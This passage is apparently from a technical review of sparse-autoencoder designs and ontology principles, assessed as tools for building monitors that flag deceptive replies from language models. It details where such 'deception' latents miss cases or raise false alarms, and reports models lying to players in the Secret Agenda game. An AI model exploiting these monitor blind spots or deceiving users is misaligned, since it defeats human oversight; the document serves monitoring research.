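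More sparsity doesn't help in this case. Since $c$ never occurs without $p$, mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

The features don't have to form a hierarchy either. In a second experiment, $c$ occurred in 20 percent of the inputs with $p$ and in 10 percent of those without it. The latent again included some of $c$ under a weak sparsity penalty, but under a penalty 100 times stronger it represented $p$ alone. When the researchers reversed the two rates, making the features negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of $c$, and a stronger penalty made no difference. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in each of these correlated cases, so the lack of a latent for $c$ caused the mixing.

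| | Absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Which features have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation it needs | A hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Parent latent's encoder | Reads less of the child | Reads more of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Stays on the parent's direction | Takes in some of the child |
| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

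The effect on a monitor depends on how $p$ and $c$ are correlated. In the strict hierarchy above, the hedged latent fires at 0.97 on $p$ and at 1.20 on $p + c$, so it catches every case. If $c$ can occur alone, the latent may fire weakly on it and cause a false alarm. For example, a "deception" latent that includes some of the "company accounts" feature might fire on an honest audit report. If the latent includes a negative amount of $c$, it fires more weakly when both features are present, which lowers recall.

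The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. They trained a copy without the new latents on the same text and compared the two. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. Absorption would not cause this shift, because it does not change the parent's decoder direction. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero.

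In one example, a single added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent whose direction changed most was one for the "rel" attribute, which such links contain.

The first prefix of the Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which should represent the broadest concepts, has 2,048 latents. That is well inside the range where hedging is severe. Narrowing the prefix would separate more parents from their children but make the parents' latents less pure.

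### Weighting the prefixes

As a remedy, *Feature Hedging* proposes multiplying each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. Mixing some of $c$ into the parent latent helps only the inner prefix. In the full dictionary, where $c$ has its own latent, the mixture adds error whenever $p$ occurs without $c$. A smaller inner weight therefore reduces hedging, but it also reduces the penalty when the parent latent fails to fire. With an inner weight of zero, the SAE is an ordinary one. Since absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, the right weight might make the two effects cancel.

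This worked almost perfectly in a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, at an inner weight of 0.25. It worked less well when the children occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's cases. The best weight, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. No single weight can suit every child, and different weights for individual latents have not been tested.

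On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and weighted each prefix at a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. They trained ten SAEs for each fraction. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, sparse probing and splitting were better than with equal weights or no nesting, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights improved scores on one test of how cleanly an SAE separates two entangled concepts but not on a closely related test, a difference the researchers could not explain.

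Bussmann's team had also tried smaller inner weights, proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds. This improved next-token predictions but increased absorption, and the team kept equal weights. The two results are compatible because the studies used different weights and had different goals for the SAE. For a monitor, the choice of weights should depend on whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm.

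### When the true features are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from the SAE. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child occurs only with its parent and siblings never occur together. Many features are also correlated. They trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents, at L0s from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting.

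They matched each latent with the true feature closest to its decoder direction and scored it as a detector for that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Their decoder directions also matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did worse, with nearly equal results. In every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so nesting doesn't remove that trade-off.

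Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but poor F1. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but their latents matched the true features less well. Anyone choosing an SAE for a monitor by its reconstruction error would therefore have picked one with poor F1.

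The ranking held when the researchers varied the overlap, the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the trees, with two exceptions. At an L0 of 15, many latents in the Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired, and their scores dropped. A new training term that revives such latents separately for each prefix reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. And when features varied greatly in strength, plain L1 SAEs matched the true directions most closely.

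Dense probes did better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.974, a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each had a threshold tuned for the best F1, while a latent counted as firing at any strength above zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most common features. Still, the features here are linear directions by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can rule out unsuitable activations as the reason the SAEs did worse.

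The benchmark reports averages over all latents, not the recall of parent latents on their children's cases. It is therefore evidence that nesting improves detectors overall, but only indirect evidence that nesting keeps broad latents firing. The benchmark's strict concept trees also favour a design made for hierarchies, and real concepts may be less orderly.

### Do the same broad latents return in a new training run?

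A monitor's designer may also want the "deception" latent to reappear when the SAE is retrained, since otherwise every new SAE needs new labels and tests. Ordinary SAEs don't reproduce their latents reliably. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the overlap in latents between runs with different random seeds shrinks as the number of latents grows.

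Nesting by dictionary size doesn't obviously make latents more consistent between runs. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs of each design on artificial data with 100 features of unequal frequency and no hierarchy. The researchers paired latents across two runs and averaged the cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.57, while Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.54 with fixed prefixes and 0.53 with random ones. The researchers attribute such instability to latents within a group still being interchangeable.

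Their design treats every latent as the end of a prefix, which raised the score to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, this stricter order made the early latents more stable than in a Matryoshka SAE. Beyond a point between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, the Matryoshka SAE with random prefixes was more stable. If broad concepts occupy the early places, a strict order would help them but hurt narrower ones.

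*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of stability, and it included nesting by sparsity level but not by dictionary size. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On GPT-2, with 64 active latents, 72 percent of latents were stable in the nested SAE and 52 percent in a Top-K SAE, but the nested SAE had a lower explained variance (0.876, compared with 0.892). In an ordinary ReLU SAE at nearly the same L0, 81 percent of latents were stable, and explained variance was 0.833. So nesting isn't necessary for stability, and much of the difference may come from how each design enforces sparsity.

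Their findings on Top-K SAEs are more encouraging for broad monitors. Stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often, while stable latents more often represented phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. Broad latents therefore seem more likely to reappear than narrow ones.

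But finding the same decoder direction in another run doesn't guarantee the same recall, because absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder direction. Two runs could each contain a "deception" latent with an identical decoder direction, even though one doesn't fire on omissions and the other doesn't fire on exaggerations. The pair would count as a perfect match in all of these studies.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to carry good latents over from one training run to the next. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, found the latents in its smallest prefix that mattered most for the model's next-token predictions, and froze the encoder directions of those latents. They then reset everything else and restarted training. They did this for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.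 When they froze random directions instead, the SAE gradually stopped using them, so the selected directions were useful to the SAE.

This shows that a core of latents can stay useful across runs, but not that separate runs would find it independently, since each round inherited the frozen directions from the one before. The researchers chose an L0 setting of 320 because few latents carried over at settings of 20 to 80, where SAEs are sparse enough for latents to be precise. SAEBench absorption scores improved with the frozen core. The researchers did not freeze the thresholds at which latents fire, so anyone using one of the 197 as a monitor would still need to measure its recall again after every retraining.

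## Does building a tree into the sparse code work better?

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which narrow latents belong to which broad one. Other designs build that relation into the code as a tree, in which a child latent can fire only if its parent does. This rule could help a monitor, but it applies only to latents that training places under the parent. If training places a "fabrication" latent under "deception", for example, the "fabrication" latent can never fire without "deception" firing too.

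### A penalty on whole branches

The idea is older than SAEs for language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, studied sparse codes for images and documents whose dictionary forms a tree. Under their rule, an entry of the code can be nonzero only if all its ancestors are nonzero too. To encourage this, they form a group $g$ for every node, made up of the node and all its descendants, and charge

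$$\Omega(f) = \sum_g \omega_g \,\lVert f_g \rVert ,$$

where $f_g$ contains the code's entries for that group and $\omega_g$ is a positive weight. A child belongs to its own group and to its parent's, so the penalty counts it twice. Once the child fires, the parent adds little to the total.

The parent direction $p$ and child direction $c$ show what this does to absorption. With all weights at 1 and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ as ordinary length, the possible codes for the input $p + c$ cost:

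| Code for $p + c$ | Parent's group | Other latent's own group | Tree penalty | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, child under parent | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Merged latent under the silent parent | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Merged latent at another root | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Under L1, a merged latent has a lower penalty than separate latents, wherever it is in the tree. Under the tree penalty, a merged latent below the parent has a penalty 0.42 higher than separate latents. But a merged latent at another root has no ancestors, so the tree penalty counts it only once. Its penalty is 1.00 lower than that of separate latents, compared with 0.59 lower under L1. The tree penalty therefore discourages latents below the parent from absorbing it, but increases the incentive for absorption by latents elsewhere.

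Giving roots and children different weights doesn't solve this. If every root has weight $\omega$ and the child has weight $\omega_c$, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\omega + \omega_c$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{2}\,\omega$ for a merged root. The penalty for separate latents is always higher by $\omega_c$.

This matters only when training also learns the directions, because no merged direction can appear in a fixed dictionary, such as the wavelets in part of Jenatton and colleagues' work. Jenatton and colleagues also learned dictionaries, but they chose the shape of the tree beforehand. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) learned the tree too, by pruning a larger one, for dictionaries of 30 to 400 image elements. An SAE for a language model has thousands of latents and no known tree to start from.

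### A small autoencoder under each broad latent

The hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, by Muchane and colleagues has two levels. It processes an activation as follows:

1. A top-level encoder scores the activation and keeps the 32 highest-scoring latents.
2. Each of these latents opens a small SAE of its own, called an expert. A matrix first projects the activation into a space of only four or eight dimensions.
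3. The expert keeps its single highest-scoring sub-latent, and a second matrix maps the result back to the full space.
4. The reconstruction adds up the top-level directions and the experts' contributions.

In symbols,

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \Bigl( z_j\, d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j\bigl(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} a\bigr) \Bigr),$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of top-level latent $j$ and $d_j$ its direction. This copies the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, with a small space for each parent's refinements.

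Absorption occurs in a Top-K SAE because merging a parent and child into one latent frees a place for another latent. In this design, a parent and its sub-latent together take up only one of the 32 places, so merging them into one top-level latent would not free any.

Other parts of the training objective are less helpful. One term, with a weight of 0.1, penalizes the error that the top level leaves when it works alone. On $p + c$, a parent latent leaves an error of 1 and pays 0.1, while a merged top-level latent pays nothing. Another term pushes each top-level encoder direction to a right angle with the other latents' decoder directions, to discourage duplicates such as several latents for "dog". An absorbed pair already satisfies it. The parent reads $p - c$ while the merged latent writes a multiple of $p + c$, and

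$$(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

The merged latent reads $c$ and the parent writes $p$, and these two directions are also at right angles. The main drawback of a merged latent is that it uses up a top-level latent that could have represented something else.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. One top-level latent fires on marriage and has sub-latents for divorce, engagement and the wedding. On the first-letter task, the H-SAE showed less absorption than a Top-K SAE, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. With 64 sub-latents per expert, it also reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needs four times the computation.

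They also checked whether the latents depend on the language of a text. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 in the H-SAE and 4.4 in the standard SAE. The gain is modest, and this test measures duplication more than recall.

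Each expert keeps only one sub-latent active, so a reply that both fabricates and omits could activate only one of the two matching sub-latents under "deception". A monitor for omissions could then miss the reply, though this would not affect a monitor for deception in general. The general monitor could still miss cases if it uses a threshold, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that soft absorption persists in H-SAEs trained on image models.

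### Gated children

*Tree SAE* uses full-sized latents throughout and allows more than two levels. It divides the dictionary into layers, which have nothing to do with the language model's layers. Latents in layer 1 hang from an artificial root and can fire freely. A latent in a later layer may have a parent in any earlier one, and a gate then sets the child to zero whenever the parent is silent:

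$$f_i^{*} = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reconstruction is cumulative. Layer 1 has to rebuild the activation alone, then layers 1 and 2 have to do it together, and so on, and the loss adds up the squared errors. This is close to the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE, so the gate is the main new element. With two layers and the input $p + c$, the errors are:

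| What fires | Error of layer 1 | Error of both layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent in layer 1, child below it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing, because the silent parent shuts off the child | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A merged latent in layer 2 that hangs from the root | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A merged latent in layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a child latent depends on its parent, the gate penalizes the parent's failure to fire. The cumulative loss also discourages merged latents in layer 2, even those attached directly to the root. But neither discourages merged latents in layer 1, and the tree penalty has the same loophole. The size of layer 1 limits how often this can happen. In the main experiments, layer 1 has 6,144 of the 24,576 latents in the two-layer version and 1,536 in the four-layer version.

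Nobody knows beforehand which latents should go under which parent, so training moves them, at first every 3,000 steps. The procedure gives each possible parent a capacity, which is the total training loss on the inputs where it fires. It then assigns children one at a time to whichever parent would have the highest capacity per child, counting the new one. Suppose latent A has a capacity of 12, latent B has a capacity of 5, and there are three children to place. The first two go to A, because 12/1 and 12/2 are both more than 5, and the third goes to B, because 5 is more than 12/3. Only children that have not fired for 10 million tokens move. Halfway through training, those that are still inactive go to the root, where they can fire without a parent.

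The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both did better than a Top-K SAE on absorption and splitting, with similar results. In further runs, the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE with about 6,000 latents and roughly as well with 49,000. The gate therefore seems to add little protection against absorption at larger sizes beyond what the cumulative loss provides. The Tree SAE did reconstruct activations better than either of the other two.

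A gate can also make a monitor's misses harder to repair. In an ordinary SAE, if a monitor misses omissions, the "omission" latent can be added to it, since that latent still fires when "deception" doesn't. In a gated tree, if the parent's encoder misses an omission, the gate silences the "omission" latent as well, so the monitor would have to use the child's score from before the gate is applied. The same problem affects the H-SAE, whose experts don't run unless their parent is among the top 32.

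### Why firing together doesn't make a parent

In an SAE without an explicit tree, researchers usually identify parents and children by looking at which latents fire together. If latent A fires on nearly all the tokens that activate latent B, they treat A as B's parent. *Tree SAE* calls this criterion activation coverage and shows two ways it goes wrong.

One problem with coverage is latents that fire very often. Latent 3098 in a four-layer Tree SAE fires on about 20 percent of tokens and has no readable meaning, yet it covers most narrow latents perfectly. The other problem is weak firing, because coverage counts any strength above zero. Latent 1343 in a two-layer Tree SAE responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Under coverage, it has several children, including a latent for Monday, which is reasonable, and latent 15275, which fires on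 "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 fires on those two words only faintly.

The remedy is a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. For each candidate child, the researchers train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which it fires. They treat the probe's direction $d^{*}$ as the child's true concept and compute

$$S = \min\bigl(d^{*}\!\cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^{*}\!\cdot d_{\text{parent}}\bigr),$$

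where the other two vectors are the latents' decoder directions. The score is high only if both latents help to write the child's concept. It is high for the Monday latent and much lower for the political one, because the "time" direction contributes little to "Republican".

The reconstruction condition isn't enough alone either. Latent 4002, which fires on word pieces such as "Mon" and "Poly", aligns with the Monday probe slightly better than the "time" latent does. It seems to represent number prefixes, so it isn't a parent of Monday, and coverage is needed to rule it out.

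An absorbed pair should show the opposite pattern from the political latent. The parent's direction is part of the child's concept, so $S$ could be high, but the two latents rarely fire together. A search for high scores with low coverage, which nobody appears to have tried, might therefore find absorption without labeled categories. It would produce false leads like latent 4002, and it could miss cases like "short", where the score could be low because the latent is only weakly aligned with the first-letter probe.

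On larger samples, the test uses 100 frequently active parents with up to five children each. It counts a pair as hierarchical if both latents are among the five that align best with the child's probe. Tree SAEs had many more such pairs than the other designs. The cumulative loss was chosen to produce this alignment, so the result is partly a check that training worked as intended. A separate check found that sibling latents fired together less than 3 percent of the time, so the children of a parent seem to cover different cases.

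### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, don't store a tree at all. They change how the encoder selects latents, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Start with a residual $r$ equal to the activation.
2. Find the latent whose direction $d$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
3. Let it fire with that strength and subtract its contribution, which leaves $r - (d \cdot r)\,d$.
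4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

If $d$ has length 1, the new residual is at right angles to the latent just chosen, because

$$d \cdot \bigl(r - (d \cdot r)\,d\bigr) = d \cdot r - d \cdot r = 0 .$$

Each latent therefore describes something that the previous one left out. This suits a hierarchy in which a child concept is its parent plus a refinement orthogonal to the parent. For example, the encoder might first extract "animal" and then what distinguishes a bird from other animals.

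Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features are at the top level, and three of those have three children each. Every input contains one top-level feature. When that feature is one of the three parents, a child is also present 60 percent of the time. If all three children absorbed their parent, the parent's latent would have a recall of 40 percent.

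The researchers also varied how similar the directions within a level were. At correlations of 0 and 0.3, the matching pursuit SAE recovered the features and their strengths. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs but made siblings point away from each other. At a correlation of 0.6, matching pursuit recovered only part of the structure within a level, and at 0.9 every design did worse.

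### Does matching pursuit prevent absorption or cause it?

*Tree SAE* reports nearly the opposite result for a real language model, GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than plain Top-K on both absorption and splitting. *SynthSAEBench* had found a similar combination.

Differences between the tests could explain much of this. In the artificial tree, the other SAEs had to meet a target L0 of 1.36, while matching pursuit ran until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the set of chosen latents stopped changing. It had no penalty for using extra latents, so merging a parent with a child brought no advantage. The GPT-2 test capped the number of latents per input, so merging freed a step for another latent.

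The matching pursuit SAE was also the only one in the artificial test that used the same direction for reading and writing. *Broken Latents* found that tying the two directions prevented absorption in a simple setting, even without choosing latents one by one. The success on the artificial tree may therefore be due as much to the tied directions as to matching pursuit.

Once a merged latent exists, matching pursuit picks it over the parent on the input $p + c$, because the merged direction has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation and the parent direction has a dot product of 1. The residual is then zero, so the parent doesn't fire, even if the encoder is allowed more steps. On $p$ alone, the parent's dot product is 1 and the merged latent's is 0.71, so the encoder picks the parent. Absorption is this pattern of the parent firing on $p$ alone but not on $p + c$. A monitor could still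 read the parent's dot product with the original activation, before any subtraction.

Costa and colleagues also measured how much the latents' directions overlap. Their dictionaries had more overlap overall than standard SAEs, but less among latents that fired together. They interpret this as a sign that the SAE reflects the hierarchy. The measurement can't distinguish this from absorption, which would look much the same because the parent and the merged latent have a cosine of 0.71 and don't fire together.

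Most of their experiments on trained networks used image models or models that link images with text. The one language test used a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and it measured reconstruction, overlap and the variety of latents in use, but not absorption. They say they did not intend to propose a better SAE, and that greedy selection can miss the best overall code. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to someone monitoring a language model, even though it comes from one small model tested on the spelling task.

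### A forest of four dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE has to rebuild the activation by itself. Every latent below the coarsest level can have one parent in the next coarser SAE. They call the resulting set of trees a feature forest.

There is no gate. Training links the levels in two softer ways. A small loss term, with a weight of 0.01, asks each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions:

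$$\Bigl\lVert f_{\text{parent}}\, d_{\text{parent}} - \sum_{j \in \text{children}} f_j\, d_j \Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions at random, 5 percent of the time, so that each must be able to replace the other. Every 5,000 steps, each latent gets the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own, except that the 20 percent of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

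The tests compared the forest with four separately trained SAEs of the same sizes, on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of about 50. The *SAEBench* absorption scores, where lower is better, were:

| Number of latents | Feature forest | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

The forest halved absorption in the two larger dictionaries with almost no loss in reconstruction (it explained 71.0 percent of the variance in the largest, compared with 71.2 percent). Luo and colleagues did not set out to reduce absorption, and they note that Matryoshka SAEs have a similar benefit.

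In the smallest dictionary, the separate SAE did slightly better. Broad latents would most naturally appear there, so someone who wants only a broad monitor might do as well with an ordinary small SAE. But the tests of the forest did not measure feature hedging, which is severe in SAEs this small.

Parents also fail to fire fairly often when their children do. On average, a parent fired on 77 percent of the tokens that activated its child, compared with 66 percent when the researchers matched separate SAEs afterwards. The figure was 75 percent at layer 6 and 80 percent at layer 20. In another model, Qwen3 4B, it was only 35 percent, compared with 31 percent for the separate SAEs. Some of these misses may be absorption within the coarser dictionary, and others may come from children with the wrong parent. Luo and colleagues add that some activations may not be hierarchical.

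In the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, the corresponding figure is 100 percent because the architecture requires it. That doesn't mean their recall is higher, since the figure leaves out deceptive replies on which neither parent nor child activates.

### Dead latents

A gated latent learns only from inputs on which its parent fires. If it starts under an unsuitable parent, it may never fire and so receive no training signal. Such latents are called dead, and they waste part of the dictionary.

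*Tree SAE* measured the effect of reallocation on dead latents in a four-layer version at an L0 of 32. Without reallocation, 8 percent of the latents in layer 3 were dead, about 740 of 9,216. With reallocation, almost none were dead in any layer after 40,000 training steps. Both runs used an extra loss term in every layer to revive dead latents. The SAEs in the main experiments used that term only in layer 1, because this improved reconstruction even though it left more latents dead. The low rate of dead latents and the good reconstruction therefore come from different settings.

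Well under 1 percent of the H-SAE's latents were dead. The term that pushes encoder and decoder directions to right angles kept that number low, but it does not reduce absorption.

Reallocation gives children only to latents that fire at least once in 50,000 tokens, because *Tree SAE* found that rarer latents should not be divided further. If the latent for a category such as "deception" fires less often than that, reallocation won't place latents for fabrications or omissions under it. They would have to go under the root or another parent, where the gate can't stop them from absorbing the "deception" latent.

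## Do learned hierarchies meet the standards of ontology design?

A gate can guarantee that a child latent never fires without its parent, but it can't make the child's concept a kind of the parent's. Ontology builders have dealt with this problem for decades. An ontology is a structured vocabulary that lists the classes in a field, such as medicine, and the relations between them, so that computers can reason about them. Most ontologies are built on "is a" links, and their builders have developed tests for whether a link is sound. The same tests apply to the hierarchies that SAEs learn and to the hierarchy of types of deception that a monitor's designer has in mind.

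### The many meanings of "is a"

Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued the common interpretations of the is-a link and suggested splitting the link into its components. Burgun and Bodenreider's *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (2001) lists six of those interpretations, from one set containing another to the relation between a set and its prototype.

Their examples come from a system that merges more than fifty families of medical vocabularies. It treated "hip dislocation" as a synonym of "acquired hip dislocation", because most dislocations are acquired, and so it classified "congenital hip dislocation" as a kind of acquired dislocation. A "deception" latent that fires mainly on fabrications can lead to the same mistake, because it is labeled with the general concept but tracks the typical case.

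Some "is a" links only mean "is generally a". Addison's disease is usually an autoimmune disease, so the system recorded it as one. But tuberculosis can also cause it, and a computer that follows the links will wrongly conclude that tuberculous Addison's disease is autoimmune. An "is a" link has to hold without exceptions, because otherwise chains of links lead to false conclusions.

Even the standard references contain bad links. In version 1.6 of WordNet, which several studies of language models use as their measure of a correct hierarchy, the broader categories above "fever" run from "symptom" through "evidence", "information" and "cognition" to "psychological feature". A model's hierarchy can therefore differ from WordNet's without being wrong.

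A link can also fail when one class does contain the other. Smith, Ceusters and colleagues (2005), in *Relations in biomedical ontologies*, argue that set inclusion is necessary for "is a" but not sufficient. Every bacterium in a particular Petri dish is a bacterium, but "bacterium in this dish" is an accident of the laboratory and no biological class. Time matters too. Every adult was once a child, so a definition that ignores time would make adults a kind of child. For things that persist through time, they define

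$$C \text{ is a } C_1 \iff \text{for all } c, t:\; c \text{ belongs to } C \text{ at } t \Rightarrow c \text{ belongs to } C_1 \text{ at } t,$$

and they accept only classes that the science itself uses. Guarino and Welty (2004), in *An Overview of OntoClean*, ask for even more: the inclusion must hold in every possible state of affairs. A record of which latents fire on which inputs covers only the inputs somebody collected. It can refute a link of this kind but never prove one.

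### Kinds and parts

A cell nucleus is part of a cell, not a kind of cell. Smith and colleagues define "$C$ part of $C_1$" to mean that every member of $C$ is, whenever it exists, part of some member of $C_1$. This definition can hold for nuclei and cells even if some cells have no nucleus. Before 2004, the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do, allowed three readings of "part of", which made three of its four rules for reasoning with the hierarchy logically incorrect.

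The distinction between parts and kinds matters for deception because latents fire on tokens, while a monitor usually evaluates whole replies. An invented sales figure is part of a deceptive reply, not a kind of deceptive reply. Detecting the figure is often good enough for a monitor to flag the reply, as long as every figure the latent flags belongs to a deceptive reply. But if a reply leaves out an audit, no token corresponds to the omission, so a latent for omissions would have to respond to the surrounding words or to the model's representation of what it left out.

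### Absorption breaks the ancestor rule

*A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* explains that under the Gene Ontology's "true path rule", a gene that carries a term also carries all the term's ancestors, and a gene that lacks a term's function must not carry any of the term's descendants. The rule also covers "part of" links if they have the one-way meaning above. *Understanding and using the meaning of statements in a bio-ontology* shows that a path combining "is a" and "part of" links is itself a valid "part of" link.

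We can apply the rule here by treating inputs as genes and latents as terms. On the word "short", the latent for that word fires but the "starts with S" latent does not, so the input has the narrow term without its ancestor, which breaks the first half of the rule. Anyone who then applies the second half will wrongly conclude that no narrower S latent applies, because "starts with S" did not fire.

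Human curators sometimes omit the parent too, for a similar reason. To keep their vocabulary small, the editors of the medical system assign each concept the most specific type available. Medical devices have their own type, so the type "manufactured object" directly contains only leftovers such as bullets, magnetic tape and corridors. This pattern looks very much like that of an absorbed latent. The omission does no harm in the medical system because the link from "medical device" to "manufactured object" is also stored, so a computer can recover the parent's missing members from its subtypes.

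An ordinary SAE stores no such links. Even with a list of absorbing latents, adding them up could produce false positives, because many of them also fire outside the parent category, as the "st" latent did on "RestController". In an ontology, every subtype lies entirely inside its parent.

### Cleaning up a hierarchy of deception

OntoClean, Guarino and Welty's method, gives each class a few formal labels and checks whether the links between classes contradict them. It shows what follows from a definition without prescribing which definition to use. One label is rigidity. A class is rigid if its members can't leave it and still exist, as with "person". It is anti-rigid if all of them can, as with "student". An anti-rigid class can't sit above a rigid one, so "student" can't sit above "person". If every person were a student by definition, nobody could stop being a student and still exist.

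Suppose a designer counts a reply as deceptive if the model gives it to make the user believe something the model takes to be false. This definition is broader than Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie because it includes true but misleading replies. The designer then has to decide what the members of the class are.

If the instances are texts, "deceptive" is anti-rigid. "The accounts are in good order" is deceptive from an assistant that knows about the discrepancies and honest from one that doesn't. But "leaves out the audit" is rigid, because adding a mention of the audit would make it a different text. An anti-rigid concept can't sit above a rigid one, so "deceptive" can't sit above "leaves out the audit". Guarino and Welty found the same error in a hierarchy that put "animal" under "agent". Its builder only meant that animals can be agents, just as omissions can be deceptive.

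The alternative is to count each reply together with its situation, including what the model knew and what the user asked, as one member. The same reply in a different situation is then a different member, so "deceptive" can be rigid. This suits a monitor better, since a model's activations depend on the context as well as on the reply.

With that choice made, the designer can check each proposed link:

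| Proposed link | Does it hold? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fabrication is a deception | Not in fiction | Count only inventions that the model presents as fact |
| An omission is a deception | No, every reply leaves something out | Put "misleading omission" under both "omission" and "deception" |
| An exaggeration is a deception | Not if it is obvious hyperbole | Count only exaggerations meant to mislead |
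| An invented source is a deception | No, it is a part and not a kind | Link it to the reply as a part |
| A role-played lie is a deception | Only if it is meant to mislead the user | Record role-play separately |
| A flattering lie is a deception | Yes | Put it under "flattery" as well |

Counting only misleading omissions as deception changes how to assess a latent's recall. An assistant that says "I can't discuss the audit" withholds information without misleading anyone. Suppose an "omission" latent fires on 100 replies, 60 of them misleading, and the "deception" latent fires on 55 of those 60 and on none of the others. The "deception" latent's recall on misleading omissions is 92 percent, and it is correct not to fire on the 40 harmless ones. If every omission counted as deception, it would seem to miss 45 percent of them.

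Role-play can't simply be excluded. If a user asks the assistant to play a swindler, and the swindler praises a worthless gold mine, the user knows it is a performance. But if the user then steps out of the story to ask whether the mine exists, and the assistant stays in character and says yes, that reply could well be deceptive.

The definition of deception also affects how to interpret the evidence from Secret Agenda, where the models lied to other players in an invented transcript and the person who set up the game knew the truth. If deception means misleading the user, there may have been none for the latents to detect, but they missed nearly all of it if misleading anyone in the conversation counts.

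Another OntoClean test is based on when two members of a category count as the same one. Guarino and Welty apply it to a proposal to make time intervals a kind of duration. 1:00 to 2:00 and 2:00 to 3:00 are different intervals but the same duration, so an interval can't be a duration. Similarly, an assistant that repeats a lie in three replies has told one lie if we count by content, but three if we count by occurrence. A monitor that flags only the first of those replies has 100 percent recall by content and 33 percent by occurrence.

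### Why a tree may be too narrow

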